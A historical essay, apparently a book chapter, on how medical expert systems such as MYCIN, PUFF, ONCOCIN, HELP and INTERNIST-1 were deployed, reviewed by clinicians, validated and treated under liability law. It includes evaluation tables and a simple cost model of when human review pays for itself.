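Liability might still have been a problem, even though MYCIN's builders didn't mention it. The project ended before any hospital had to decide whether to let its doctors rely on MYCIN, which is when the hospital's lawyers would probably have taken an interest. There is separate evidence on whether doctors themselves worried about legal risk.

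Liability is a poor explanation for why MYCIN was never installed, because the program never had authority to make decisions. The team's first grant application, in 1973, described it as a source of "consultative advice", and a doctor would have had to write every prescription. Fear of lawsuits could be a good reason to keep it in that role, but it doesn't explain why doctors never got as far as consulting it. Much of the reason is that they would have had to spend an hour at a terminal, retyping results that another computer already held. When the team designed ONCOCIN, its next medical system, one of its first tasks was to study how information moved around the clinic.

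## Medical systems that did enter routine use

Some medical expert systems entered routine use, although MYCIN never did. In 1979 the lung laboratory at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco began using PUFF, which drafted reports on breathing tests. Stanford's cancer clinic started using ONCOCIN, which gave advice on chemotherapy, in 1981. LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City ran medical rules inside HELP, the computer system that held its patients' records.

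### PUFF and the signed lung report

Patients at the San Francisco laboratory breathed into instruments that measured how much air their lungs held, how fast they could move it and how well gases passed between lungs and blood. A specialist then dictated an interpretation for a typed report. The wording was much the same for each patient, and the specialists had been considering automating the task for several years. *PUFF* (Aikins, Kunz and colleagues, 1983) reports that the specialists had struggled to write their criteria as an ordinary program but found it much easier to express them as rules.

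The first version of PUFF had 64 rules and ran on EMYCIN, which was MYCIN without its medical knowledge. One rule concerns mid-expiratory flow, the speed of the air in the middle of a forced breath out. If this is between 35% and 45% of the value predicted for a healthy person of the same sex and size, and the patient can breathe out more than 80% of the predicted volume, the rule concludes with a certainty factor of 0.5 that the airways are moderately obstructed. A 69-year-old woman tested in May 1980 had values of 39% and 86%, which satisfy the rule. Taking her other results into account, PUFF diagnosed moderately severe obstruction of the kind found in emphysema.

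A doctor had made the same diagnosis four years earlier, when the patient's results were almost identical. Both times, the amount of air she could force out in one second rose from 1.5 to 1.6 litres after she took a drug meant to widen her airways. The doctor's report had called this virtually no change, whereas PUFF reported a moderate improvement in flow. Both reports suggested that she might benefit from using the drug for longer.

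The EMYCIN version of PUFF required its user to answer questions, as MYCIN did, which would have been impractical in a working laboratory. The team rewrote the rules in BASIC, a simpler programming language, for the hospital's PDP-11 computer, so that the hospital's computer staff could maintain the program. The test results were already on a computer there, so PUFF read the facts it needed from a file and nobody had to type in anything extra. The BASIC version eventually had 400 rules.

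A specialist read each draft, corrected it on the screen if necessary, then printed it for a doctor's signature. By the time Aikins and colleagues described it, PUFF was handling about ten patients a day and had interpreted over 4,000 cases. The specialists accepted about 85% of its reports unchanged. Most of the others needed only an extra sentence comparing the results with those from earlier visits. PUFF couldn't make that comparison because it considered each visit separately. Of the five levels of authority, PUFF belongs to the one in which the system writes drafts for a person to sign.

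PUFF's developers tuned its rules on 107 old cases until the specialist who had supplied the rules was satisfied. They then froze the program and tested it on 144 new cases, which the same specialist and a doctor from another medical centre also interpreted. PUFF's severity ratings were within one degree of the specialist's in 96% of comparisons and of the outside doctor's in 89%. The two doctors' ratings were within one degree of each other in 92%.

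These percentages are high partly because many patients didn't have the disease in question and everyone could see that. *PUFF/VM Project*, an earlier progress report, also gives the agreement for only those patients in whom the specialist found a particular problem. For poor passage of gas into the blood, known as a diffusion defect, the outside doctor's rating was close in just 60% of these patients and PUFF's in 80%. The number of patients each of them diagnosed explains why:

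| Diagnosis | Specialist who supplied the rules | PUFF | Outside doctor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 31 | 30 | 26 |
| Obstructed airways | 79 | 89 | 85 |
| Restricted lungs | 52 | 55 | 45 |
| Diffusion defect | 53 | 52 | 35 |

PUFF diagnosed diffusion defects about as often as the specialist and much more often than the outside doctor. So PUFF's rules reflected the specialist's habits as well as his knowledge. This probably helped its acceptance in his laboratory, where the reports read much as he would have written them, but another hospital might have had to correct more than 15% of them.

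PUFF and MYCIN began with the same engine and much the same research group. PUFF got its data automatically and saved specialists some dictation, while MYCIN would have given doctors extra work. But PUFF's lung reports only informed the doctor who decided on treatment, whereas MYCIN recommended drugs and doses. PUFF's acceptance alone therefore can't show whether hospitals would have accepted a program that gave riskier advice.

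### ONCOCIN and the form that doctors already filled in

ONCOCIN gave riskier advice, recommending chemotherapy for patients enrolled in experimental treatment plans, known as protocols. An excessive dose can be dangerous, and too little may fail to control the cancer. The existing written protocols gave the team a good source of rules, and Stanford's cancer specialists added their judgement about unusual cases.

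Doctors at the clinic recorded each visit on a flow sheet, a large paper form with a column for every date. The ONCOCIN team put the form on a screen. After examining a patient, the doctor filled in the new column at a terminal while a separate program worked out a treatment. The recommendation was usually ready by the time the doctor finished. The doctor could accept or change it, and could also adjust the tests ONCOCIN suggested. A printer then produced a progress note for the doctor to check and sign, and another at the front desk printed a list of tests and the date of the next visit.

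Entering data into ONCOCIN took five to seven minutes and replaced the paper form. Doctors could learn the system in half an hour. They entered data with a pad of 21 keys, including "Yes", "No" and "Next Blank", and could fill in the form in any order and leave most of it empty. ONCOCIN required only the white cell count, the platelet count and any recent radiation treatment, which were crucial for choosing a safe treatment. It could reason forward from whatever doctors entered, whereas MYCIN's backward chaining had made them wait for the program to reach the fact they thought important.

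The designers had consulted doctors throughout but still misjudged some things. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* reports that the first version annoyed doctors by interrupting them with questions that weren't on the paper form. That version also required a reason for even tiny dose changes, though a doctor might just have rounded a dose to suit the size of a pill. The team moved the extra questions to a later part of the form and let doctors vary each drug's dose within a set range without explanation.

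The Stanford group also added a printed progress note to ONCOCIN after doctors asked for one. This immediately made the system more attractive because doctors no longer had to dictate the note themselves. In the group's 1980 survey, doctors had rated the ability to explain its reasoning as the most important feature of a medical adviser, and ONCOCIN did display a short justification for each dose. But once doctors had a real system, saving a few minutes of dictation seems to have mattered a good deal too.

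ONCOCIN also produced drafts for doctors to sign. During training, the team told doctors that they remained the ultimate decision makers. The system's use was routine only in a limited sense, because it covered a few cancers and was at first available only three mornings a week. Even after the team extended its hours, it remained an exception to the clinic's daily routine. It also relied on a data manager, who trained the doctors, kept the records current and was on hand whenever the system was running.

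The team ran formal studies of doctors' attitudes, the completeness of their records and the quality of treatment, but the chapter doesn't report the results. Hickam and colleagues published one of the evaluations in 1985 and found that ONCOCIN's advice on lymphoma was similar to the treatment that doctors in the clinic gave. That is reassuring about the advice, but it doesn't show whether patients did better with it.

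In *Anticipating the Second Decade*, Shortliffe and Clancey wanted developers to show first that doctors needed a system, that it performed like an expert and was usable, and that doctors accepted it. Developers should then show that it changed treatment, helped patients and was worth its cost. Shortliffe and Clancey knew of no medical system that had rigorously passed all these tests. For most systems, developers had checked only whether the decisions were as good as an expert's.

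### HELP and the hospital's own data

Gardner (1999), one of HELP's developers, describes it as the first hospital information system to both collect the data needed for clinical decisions and include a medical knowledge base and an inference engine. Laboratory results and other clinical records went into a single database, so a rule could run as soon as a result arrived. MYCIN's team had hoped to monitor prescriptions in this way, but would first have had to connect three separate computers.

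One HELP program looked for laboratory results that indicated a life-threatening condition. *Development of a Computerized Laboratory Alerting System* (Bradshaw, Gardner and Pryor, 1989) explains that the program posted alerts on terminals in the nursing divisions, where staff reviewed and acknowledged them. In one version, the alert appeared only when someone next looked up that patient's laboratory results, so an urgent warning could remain unread.

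These alerts don't fit neatly into any of the five levels. They are closest to advice on request because staff could ignore them, but they appeared without a request. They could therefore help a doctor who did not suspect a problem, which MYCIN could not. Nobody reviewed the cases in which the program issued no alert. This did no harm as long as staff kept reading the results themselves, but it could become dangerous if they started to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

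HELP also advised on antibiotics, which had been MYCIN's subject. Pestotnik and colleagues reported in 1996 on how antibiotic use at LDS Hospital had changed under this program:

| Measure | Earlier figure | 1994 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surgical patients given antibiotics in the two hours before the operation | 40% (1985) | 99.1% |
| Average number of antibiotic doses per patient | 19 (1985) | 5.3 |
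| Antibiotics' share of spending on drugs | 24.8% (1988) | 12.9% |
| Mortality | 3.65% (1988) | 2.65% |
| Patients receiving antibiotics | 31.8% (1988) | 53.1% |

The program probably caused the change in timing, because the change is very large and is the sort of thing a reminder can fix. The fall in mortality is weaker evidence, because there was no control group and many other things about a hospital change in six years. A much larger share of patients was also getting antibiotics by 1994, many of them presumably to prevent infection rather than treat it, so any figure for patients given antibiotics covers a healthier group than before.

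### Who turned the dial on the ventilator

The HELP system's ventilator protocols came closest to controlling a machine. In 1987 LDS Hospital began a trial of a new treatment for severe respiratory failure. The researchers worried that staff would pay more attention to patients on the new treatment, so they wanted a standard way to manage oxygen for everyone in the trial. A team of 14 doctors and nurses agreed on about 25 pages of flow diagrams, which programmers turned into roughly 12,000 lines of code.

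The program ran when a new measurement of the patient's blood oxygen reached the database. It combined this with other data, such as the ventilator settings, and displayed an instruction on the bedside terminal, such as to raise the oxygen in the air supply from 50% to 60%. A member of staff then decided whether to change the setting. Although the program gave instructions around the clock, it did not adjust the ventilator. It therefore belongs with the systems that produce drafts for a person to approve, with staff giving approval by turning a dial instead of signing.

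*Performance of computerized protocols for the management of arterial oxygenation* (Henderson, Crapo and colleagues, 1992) reviewed all 21,347 instructions for the first 80 patients. Staff followed 63.8% of them for the first eight patients and 92.3% after that, as the programmers removed errors and people got used to the system. Overall, about 90% of the instructions were counted as correct, which meant only that they matched the flow diagrams on paper. Instructions that didn't match might still have been reasonable treatment, and if the diagrams were wrong, following them could have been unwise.

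For 12 of the patients, Henderson and colleagues also worked out how often staff followed each kind:

| | Followed | Not followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct instructions | 2,278 | 59 |
| Incorrect instructions | 82 | 218 |

Human review stopped most of the program's incorrect instructions from being carried out. If the program had controlled the ventilators, 300 of its 2,637 actions (11.4%) would have departed from the protocol. Staff carried out only 82 incorrect instructions, about 3% of the total, though they also ignored 59 correct ones. They had learned to predict what the program would recommend, so when an instruction looked odd, they checked the record, corrected it and ran the program again.

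Henderson and colleagues do not think the 82 instructions that staff followed show blind obedience, because each step was small, many of the instructions may have been medically acceptable anyway, and nobody reported harm to a patient. These reasons are plausible, but the absence of reported harm is weak evidence, because it would be hard to trace a setback to one adjustment in a ward full of critically ill people.

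After the first eight patients, software errors affected less than 1% of instructions. The most common problem was data that did not represent the patient's condition, mostly because staff entered it late. If a nurse changed a ventilator setting during an emergency and recorded it 20 minutes later, the program would use the old setting in the meantime. Brief disturbances also led to unsuitable instructions. Turning a patient over, for example, can lower the oxygen reading for a moment, and staff knew to ignore an instruction based on that reading.

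Controllers in the cement industry were already adjusting kilns without approval, and the task on the ward was similar in some ways. Both programs made small changes, measured the result and could correct themselves. The main differences were that a mistake on the ward could harm a patient and that the ward's data depended on busy people typing it in. Better instruments could remove much of the dependence on typing, and the hospital was testing automatic data collection when Henderson and colleagues wrote. But automatic collection wouldn't necessarily identify a misleading reading caused by turning the patient.

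The PUFF team also developed VM, a similar program that suggested ventilator changes based on 30 measurements taken every two or ten minutes. VM did not reach routine use in the period *PUFF/VM Project* covers. The developers had demonstrated it only with data recorded on tape, and were still finishing the link between the hospital's computer and Stanford's.

In the LDS trial, 39% of patients survived, compared with 9% of patients treated years earlier, though other improvements in care could account for much of the gap. A later randomised trial in several hospitals provides better evidence. Patients whose staff used the protocols had less organ failure and fewer lung injuries caused by overinflation. Staff followed 94% of 38,546 instructions, so the approach also worked outside the hospital where it began.

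The hospital's owner, Intermountain Healthcare, kept people in the process even after good results. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* (2022) describes ventilator protocols across Intermountain's intensive care units that still only proposed changes. A clinician, usually a respiratory therapist, made the final decision on each one.

### Programs for any diagnosis

PUFF, ONCOCIN and the HELP programs each dealt with a narrow task. Programs for general diagnosis were much less successful. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987) reported that few programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to doctors. The rule-based systems that worked in medicine were confined to a few limited jobs, such as interpreting lung tests.

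The best-known general program was INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, which tried to cover most of internal medicine. It used a profile of each disease instead of chains of rules. Each finding in a profile had one number for how often the disease produced it and another for how strongly it suggested the disease. A third number measured the finding's general importance, so that massive bleeding counted for more than a sore back. INTERNIST-1 compared the patient with the profiles and ranked the diseases by their scores.

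An earlier program treated all diseases as alternatives to each other, so it had trouble with patients who had two at once. If a patient had both pneumonia and gallstones, the findings for one counted against the other, and neither disease explained all the findings. INTERNIST-1 picked out a group of diseases that really were alternatives, chose among them, and left the rest for later.

INTERNIST-1's developers, Miller, Pople and Myers, published a test of the system in 1982 using 19 difficult cases from a medical journal, with 43 established diagnoses in total. INTERNIST-1 identified 25 of these, the doctors who had treated the patients identified 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in the journal identified 35. This was a respectable result on very hard cases, but not good enough to persuade a hospital to replace an expert.

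Schwartz and colleagues considered programs of this type too weak to act as consultants. The programs couldn't follow a disease as it developed, allow for the effects of earlier treatment, recognise how one illness might disguise another or explain their conclusions properly. But Schwartz's group saw a more modest use for INTERNIST-1's database. It gave a number where a textbook might describe a symptom as "common", and it could generate a checklist of diseases that a doctor might have overlooked.

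QMR (Quick Medical Reference) gave doctors INTERNIST-1's database on a personal computer, where they could look up a disease, see what might explain a combination of findings or request a list of possible diagnoses. DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, produced a ranked list of diseases from the findings a doctor entered, and could show why each was on it. From 1987, doctors elsewhere could use it over a computer network. Both programs gave advice on request, while INTERNIST-1 itself remained a demonstration. It is harder to say whether QMR and DXplain were in routine use than it is for PUFF, because a program's availability doesn't show how often doctors used it.

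In 1994 Berner and colleagues compared QMR and DXplain with two other diagnostic programs, Iliad and Meditel, on 105 difficult cases that ten experts had prepared from real patients. The correct diagnosis appeared on a program's list of possible diagnoses in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, only 19% to 37% of the diagnoses on a list were relevant. The programs left out more than half of the diagnoses that the experts had thought reasonable, but each program added about two per case that the experts hadn't considered and then agreed were relevant.

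Such a list would be useless as a final diagnosis, because if it had 20 entries and a quarter were relevant, the doctor would have to discard 15. But it could be quite valuable as a reminder, because an expert could read 20 names in a minute or so and find two good ideas. The result therefore supports the limited role that QMR's developers had in mind for these programs.

Two of those developers, Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, had made the general argument in 1990. They announced the demise of what they called the "Greek Oracle" model, in which a doctor gives a program the facts and waits passively for the answer. They argued that the doctor knows far more about the patient than anyone could type in, and can often tell at a glance that a suggestion makes no sense. So a program should help with the particular step where the doctor is stuck, and leave the doctor in control of the rest. Wyatt,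 who thought systems like MYCIN "patronised their users", welcomed this approach and highlighted its forward reasoning from the available data and its connection to existing records.

One weakness of this argument is that the doctors who most need help with a diagnosis may be the least able to pick the right one from a long list. Berner and colleagues therefore recommended the programs for doctors who could recognise the relevant suggestions and ignore the others. But an oracle that gives a single confident answer has the same problem, because a doctor who can't judge a list of 20 diseases can't judge that answer either.

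Doctors may have needed advice about treatment more than advice about diagnosis, even when the diagnostic advice was good. Wyatt cites a study of doctors with access to a database of medical research, in which 6% of their searches were about diagnosis and 41% were about treatment. A 1998 review that he also cites found clear improvements in practice in 33 of 45 trials of programs that advised on treatment or prevention, but in only one of five trials of diagnostic programs. Five trials are too few to be conclusive, and one program for chest pain failed for a reason unrelated to its advice. Patients were waiting mainly because the cardiac unit had too few beds.

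A diagnostic program from Leeds for patients with acute abdominal pain did much better. According to Wyatt, it halved serious errors and unnecessary operations in 12 hospitals. It calculated probabilities from 55 clinical findings instead of applying specialists' rules, so it was not an expert system in the sense used here. But like PUFF, it addressed one problem that the same doctors faced repeatedly, and they could get an answer without describing the whole patient.

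## What a mistake cost and how it came to light

A specialist checked each of PUFF's lung reports before a doctor signed it, so mistakes could be caught before anyone acted on them. When American Express let AA approve a charge by itself, nobody reviewed the decision, and the company would probably learn of a mistake when the cardholder disputed the bill or failed to pay it.

Checking a system's answers before acting on them keeps a person in every decision, so a task can stay advisory partly because its answers are easy to check. When mistakes come to light after action, the owner can count them and decide whether to keep paying for review or let the system act without it.

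O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, say that an organisation can put a system into use and let its users find the errors only if errors do little harm and the users can recognise them. For example, a mechanic who follows a program's advice knows something is wrong if the machine still doesn't work, but a lender that refuses a good borrower never learns that the borrower would have repaid the loan.

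XCON allowed both kinds of check. An editor could read the diagram, and technicians or the customer would eventually notice a missing part if the editor didn't. Bobrow and colleagues explain that customers paid once their machines were working, so a wrong configuration could delay payment to Digital while everyone waited for parts. They also report that XCON let the technical editors concentrate on interesting problems instead of repetitive daily work. This suggests that by 1986 the editors were no longer reading every routine diagram closely, though they don't say so directly.

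### When review pays for itself

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when an owner should pay for review. Suppose a system makes many similar decisions, and let

- e be the share of its decisions that are wrong,
- L be the average loss from a wrong decision,
- q be the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches, and
- r be the cost of reviewing one decision.

Review saves an average of qeL per decision and costs r, so it pays when

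qeL > r

Suppose an expert system is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers catch 80% of its mistakes and each review costs $10. In 1,000 decisions, the system makes 50 mistakes and the reviewers catch 40. Reviewing every decision costs $10,000, so review breaks even if each mistake caught would have cost $250. If mistakes cost less than that, the owner saves money by letting the system act alone.

As a system improves, a mistake has to cost more before review is worth its cost. If the error rate falls to 1%, review is worthwhile only when a mistake costs more than $1,250. A system can therefore be given more authority while the stakes stay the same, which is roughly what happened when General Motors moved its operator program's rules from advisory to active mode.

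The threshold also depends on what else the reviewers could be doing. None of the four explanations of authority accounted for the Credit Assistant's control panel, which let managers hand over cases to the system on busy days. In this model, a busy day raises the review cost, r. If a $10 review also keeps an analyst from more serious work worth another $10, the threshold doubles from $250 to $500, and some cases that would otherwise be worth reviewing no longer are.

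The reviewers' success rate, q, can also change, because the system's answer may influence the person checking it. O'Keefe and O'Leary describe a test of EDP-XPERT, a program that assessed the controls in computerised accounting systems. Auditors gave their own assessment, saw the program's, and could then revise theirs. In a trial with fairly junior specialists, a significant number changed their answers. That is good if the program was right, but a reviewer who defers to it will also miss some of its mistakes.

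### Spoiled answers and rare disasters

Reviewers sometimes make things worse by rejecting correct answers, which the model leaves out. Staff at LDS Hospital caught about 73% of the incorrect ventilator instructions but also ignored about 2.5% of the correct ones. Their review still prevented more than three times as many departures from the protocol as it caused.

In the invented example, the system gets 950 of its 1,000 decisions right. If reviewers turn 1% of these into mistakes, they add 9.5 mistakes, and the net number avoided falls from 40 to 30.5. If the added mistakes cost as much as the others, the threshold rises from $250 to $328. If reviewers make more than about 4.2% of the correct answers wrong, they add more mistakes than they remove, so review loses money however much a mistake costs.

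An average loss calculated from past mistakes can also miss a rare, very expensive one. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 mistakes cost $50 each and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $1,050, so review is well worth $10 a decision. But an owner who has seen only 100 mistakes has about a 90% chance of never having seen a $1 million one. That owner would estimate the average loss at $50 and drop the review. Even a correct average is a poor guide if one mistake could bankrupt the company or kill someone.

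The most common difficulty is that nobody knows the error rate, e. An owner with reviewers can partly do without it, because the formula uses only the product qe, the share of decisions that reviewers rightly correct. Digital's problem reports came close to measuring this share, once the engineer had set aside the mistaken complaints. But if the review stops, so does the count, and if the company then launches new products and the error rate doubles, it will find out only if someone still checks a sample or the mistakes come to light some other way.

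### Whether high stakes favour a person

When a machine makes fewer mistakes than a person working alone, higher stakes strengthen the case for letting it decide, even though it seems natural to leave those decisions to a person. Suppose the person is wrong 10% of the time and the machine 5%. On average, the machine saves $5 per decision if each mistake costs $100, and $50,000 if each costs $1 million.

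High stakes also strengthen the case for a reviewer, provided the reviewer does more good than harm. The reviewers in the example above catch 80% of mistakes and spoil 1% of correct answers, which leaves only about 2% of the final decisions wrong. High stakes favour the arrangement that makes the fewest serious mistakes, which here is the machine with a person checking it.

A program that makes fewer mistakes than a person can still lose more money if its mistakes are worse. If the person errs in 10% of decisions at an average cost of $100, and the program errs in 5% at an average cost of $1,000, the person loses $10 per decision and the program loses $50. This is a realistic worry about programs without common sense, such as Authorizer's Assistant (AA) and MYCIN.

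The argument also depends on measuring both error rates on the same kind of case. Comparing AA with human authorizers was the right sort of test, but AA's advantage is hard to use without a definition of a correct decision. MYCIN's drugs would have worked in all ten of its meningitis cases, but ten cases are too few to show that the failure rate was low. A program that failed in 26% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of no failures in ten. To be equally sure that the failure rate was below 1%, the team would have needed about 300 consecutive cases without a failure.

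O'Keefe and O'Leary distinguish two risks in deciding whether to accept a system. The builder's risk is the chance of rejecting a system that is good enough, and the user's risk is the chance of accepting one that isn't. They say a high user's risk was acceptable for XCON because the people who did the job before it had performed rather poorly. For medical systems, they say the user's risk must be practically zero, which they admit is very difficult to show.

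Demanding more evidence when lives are at stake is reasonable, because a wrong estimate of the error rate does more harm. O'Keefe and O'Leary compare XCON with the people it replaced, but they don't make the same comparison for medical programs. MYCIN's builders cited a hospital study in which a panel had judged most antibiotic decisions irrational. If a program would have done better, rejecting it also harmed patients, so "builder's risk" is a misleading name for the risk of rejecting a good program.

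According to Bobrow and colleagues, Digital almost cancelled XCON three times because the word "expert" had raised very high expectations and the prototype kept making mistakes. People were comparing it with a perfect expert rather than with the technical editors.

### How builders chose a task

Published advice on which tasks to attempt was available to builders of expert systems in the 1980s. *Selection of an Appropriate Domain for an Expert System* (Prerau, 1985) listed the features of a suitable task. Prerau's team had developed the list and repeatedly revised it during a large project at GTE Laboratories. It covered the task, the expert, the users and their managers. One requirement was that users understand that even a successful system might not always be right.

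Slagle and Wick (1988), in *A Method for Evaluating Candidate* Expert System Applications, turned a longer version of Prerau's list into a score. They had 24 essential features and 16 desirable ones. The builders give each feature a weight from 0 to 10 for its importance, and keep the same weights for every task they consider. They then rate each task from 0 to 10 on every feature. The score is the weighted average:

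score = sum of (weight × rating) / sum of weights

If an important essential feature rates 3 or less and the builders can't change the task to improve it, they discard the task whatever its score.

Slagle and Wick applied the method to a request from a power company, which wanted a system that would help less experienced inspectors look for signs that a concrete dam might fail. Some of the 40 lines on their form were:

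| Feature | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test cases are available | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Experts agree on good solutions | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Expert does not use physical skills | 10 | 7 | 70 |
| Task does not require an optimal solution | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Task does not require a real-time response | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| System interacts with the user | 4 | 10 | 40 |

The rating for physical skills is lower because an inspector has to judge cracks and discolouration by eye. The 40 products add up to 2,650 and the weights to 285, so the dam scored 2,650 / 285, or 9.30.

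A dam failure can kill people, yet the form has no line for how much harm a mistake could do. The closest line is about optimal solutions, which Slagle and Wick take to mean that a reasonable number of errors should be acceptable. They gave the dam project full marks on it, perhaps because an inspector would still make the judgement. But the company wanted to send less experienced inspectors, who would be less likely to notice bad advice.

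Lowering that rating would have made little difference unless it led the builders to discard the task. A rating of 4, just high enough to keep the task, would still have given the dam a score of 9.13. A dating service that approached the same group scored only 7.00, mainly because its staff distrusted the idea and thought customers would dislike being matched by a computer. So the method ranked a dangerous task with a willing owner above a fairly harmless one with a reluctant owner.

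The form put more weight on whether people could recognise a mistake. Test cases and agreement among experts had a combined weight of 20, compared with 8 for tolerance of errors. Having test cases and experts who agree makes it easier to measure a system's error rate before anyone relies on it.

The advice also slightly favoured advisory systems. Slagle and Wick thought users would be reluctant to accept a program that just took in data and produced an answer, and they warned that real-time work made a project harder. F. L. Smidth's kiln controller would have scored lower on both counts, but only slightly. Zero ratings for interacting with the user, asking intelligent questions and avoiding real-time work would together have lowered a task's score by less than half a point. The method was for choosing what to build, and it did not specify how much the finished system should decide.

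### Testing a system when experts disagree

Most builders did not measure error rates carefully. *Validation of Expert System Performance* (1986), a technical report from Virginia Tech, judged that testing had mostly been ad hoc and informal, and in some cases "of dubious value". In a 1987 article, O'Keefe, Balci and Smith separated verification, "building the system right", from validation, "building the right system". A program can apply every rule as its builders intended and still give bad advice because the rules are bad.

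O'Keefe and O'Leary show that the obvious test of an expert system, counting how often it gives the expert's answer on old cases, can be very misleading. In a typical year, 95 to 98% of American firms do not go bankrupt, so a program that never predicts a bankruptcy would be right at least 95% of the time but would be useless for finding the firms that fail. O'Keefe, Balci and Smith therefore cared less about the number of test cases than about how well they covered the problems the system would be used on.

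Later events can't always show whether a prediction was right. In one example, a bank's expert predicts that a company will be in trouble within a year, and the bank withdraws its support. If the company then does badly, the expert may have been right, or the bank may have caused the trouble by withdrawing. A program that made the same prediction would look accurate in both cases.

That leaves the judgement of experts, who may disagree with each other or be wrong. One of the 1993 survey's two authors helped develop a personnel selection system and found several test cases where the system differed from the expert because the expert had missed or misread something. Counting every difference as the system's error would have understated its accuracy.

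For cases where experts disagree, O'Keefe and O'Leary recommend a blinded comparison like MYCIN's third trial. This method doesn't assume that any particular human is right, but it takes a lot of expert time, and someone has to put all the answers into the same form. Builders could therefore usually do it only once, just before release.

They also recommend a statistic called kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. In their example, a system and an expert each sort 20 cases into categories A, B and C:

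| | Expert: A | Expert: B | Expert: C | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System: A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| System: B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| System: C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 4 | 3 | 20 |

They agree on 13 cases, or 65%. But both choose A for 65% of cases, so they would both pick A by chance about 42% of the time. Adding the chance matches on B and C brings the total to about 49%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

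kappa = (0.65 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With only 20 cases, a kappa of 0.32 is not statistically distinguishable from 0, even though 65% agreement might sound respectable. A program that never predicted bankruptcy would have a kappa of exactly 0.

Before testing the system, the builders should calculate kappa for the experts alone. If the experts agree well, their shared judgement can serve as the comparison for the system. If they don't, comparing each pair shows who agrees with whom, and whether the system matches only one side. This would reveal a case like PUFF's, where the program reproduced its own specialist's habits. Kappa can't show which side is right, so someone still has to choose the standard the system must meet.

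A small test can also make a system look better than it is if the builders start by assuming that it is good. O'Keefe, Balci and Smith treated validation as a statistical test of the claim that the system performs acceptably, which stands unless the evidence contradicts it. Hilden and Habbema objected in 1990 that the builders should have to show that the system is good. Their objection is strongest where a mistake has serious consequences, because even a fairly bad system may pass a test of ten or twenty cases.

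The easiest validation method was to have the expert who supplied the rules sign a statement that the program performed at the expert's own level. O'Keefe and O'Leary doubted that this validated anything, but saw that it could be useful if legal liability came into question.

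## Whether liability and regulation kept medical systems advisory

An expert's signed statement that a program performed well might have helped its builders in court, but in the 1980s nobody could be sure what a court would want to know. Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's developers, examined the problem with a philosopher and a lawyer in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs* (Miller, Schaffner and Meisel, 1985). They listed questions that still had "few if any definitive answers", including what legal status a program that gives medical advice had, who should use such programs, and how a regulator, doctor or patient could tell whether one was safe.

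Liability could explain why medical systems stayed advisory, because the law was somewhat more lenient toward programs that advised doctors than toward programs that acted alone.

### The doctor between the program and the patient

*Computer-Aided Medicine* (Mortimer, 1989) describes two main claims an injured patient could bring. To prove negligence, the patient must show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the appropriate standard and so caused the injury. Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective and unreasonably dangerous product is liable for the injuries the product causes, even if the company took all possible care.

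Negligence is much harder to prove when the injury involves software. The patient might have to find the mistake in a long program, show who was responsible for it and prove that the harm was foreseeable. Strict liability requires less proof, at least for a manufacturing defect, where the product differs from its design.

MYCIN calculated a dose of gentamicin at 1.7 milligrams per kilogram. If a company had sold copies in which a typist had entered 17, that would be a manufacturing defect. If the specialists had chosen too high a figure, it would be a design defect, which courts usually judge by a standard close to negligence. Mortimer warns that the two kinds of defect are hard to tell apart in software. They would be especially hard to tell apart in an expert system, where specialists and programmers worked out the rules together.

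The doctor's independent judgement affected both claims. Mortimer compares a medical program to a navigational chart, which a professional may trust for its data but must not follow blindly. A doctor can reasonably rely on a program to flag abnormal test results, but must still notice when a patient has an unusual susceptibility that the program doesn't check for. A doctor who relies on the program unreasonably may be negligent, and the patient could then have a claim against the doctor as well as any claim against the program's maker.

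The doctor's involvement also gave the maker a defence against strict liability, which applies to products rather than services. When a hypodermic needle broke in a dental patient's jaw, a New Jersey court refused to hold the dentist strictly liable because the patient had come for the dentist's skill. It placed liability on the manufacturer instead. But the maker of a medical program could argue that its product never reached the patient directly, and that a program wasn't unreasonably dangerous if a doctor had to intervene. Mortimer thought patients should still be able to recover for manufacturing defects, since the program was meant to benefit them. Mortimer found the case for strict liability much simpler for a mass-produced program that people used at home without a doctor.

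A company had a legal reason to sell a program that advised doctors rather than one that acted alone. But liability could also discourage routine use of advisory programs, because a doctor who had to answer for advice that was difficult to check might prefer not to use the program at all.

### The risk of ignoring good advice

Doctors could also worry about being sued for not using a program. Averill (1984), in *Computers in the Courtroom*, suggested that courts might require doctors to consult diagnostic computers once these were ready for clinical use. Mortimer thought a doctor might be liable for not relying on an expert system that proved more reliable than human judgement.

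The *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932 set a precedent in shipping. An American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful device.

This risk was probably remote for a doctor in the 1980s, because courts generally judge malpractice by what other specialists would have done, and very few specialists were consulting expert systems. If a program had become common, a doctor would have had a legal reason to consult it but still a legal reason not to follow it blindly, and both are reasons to use it as an adviser.

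### What courts have decided

Mortimer found no case that set a standard for computer programs in medicine, so hopes and fears about liability in the 1980s rested on analogies with needles, charts and contact lenses.

Relevant court cases were still scarce decades later. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, in and outside medicine. None of the cases it describes involves one of the expert systems discussed here.

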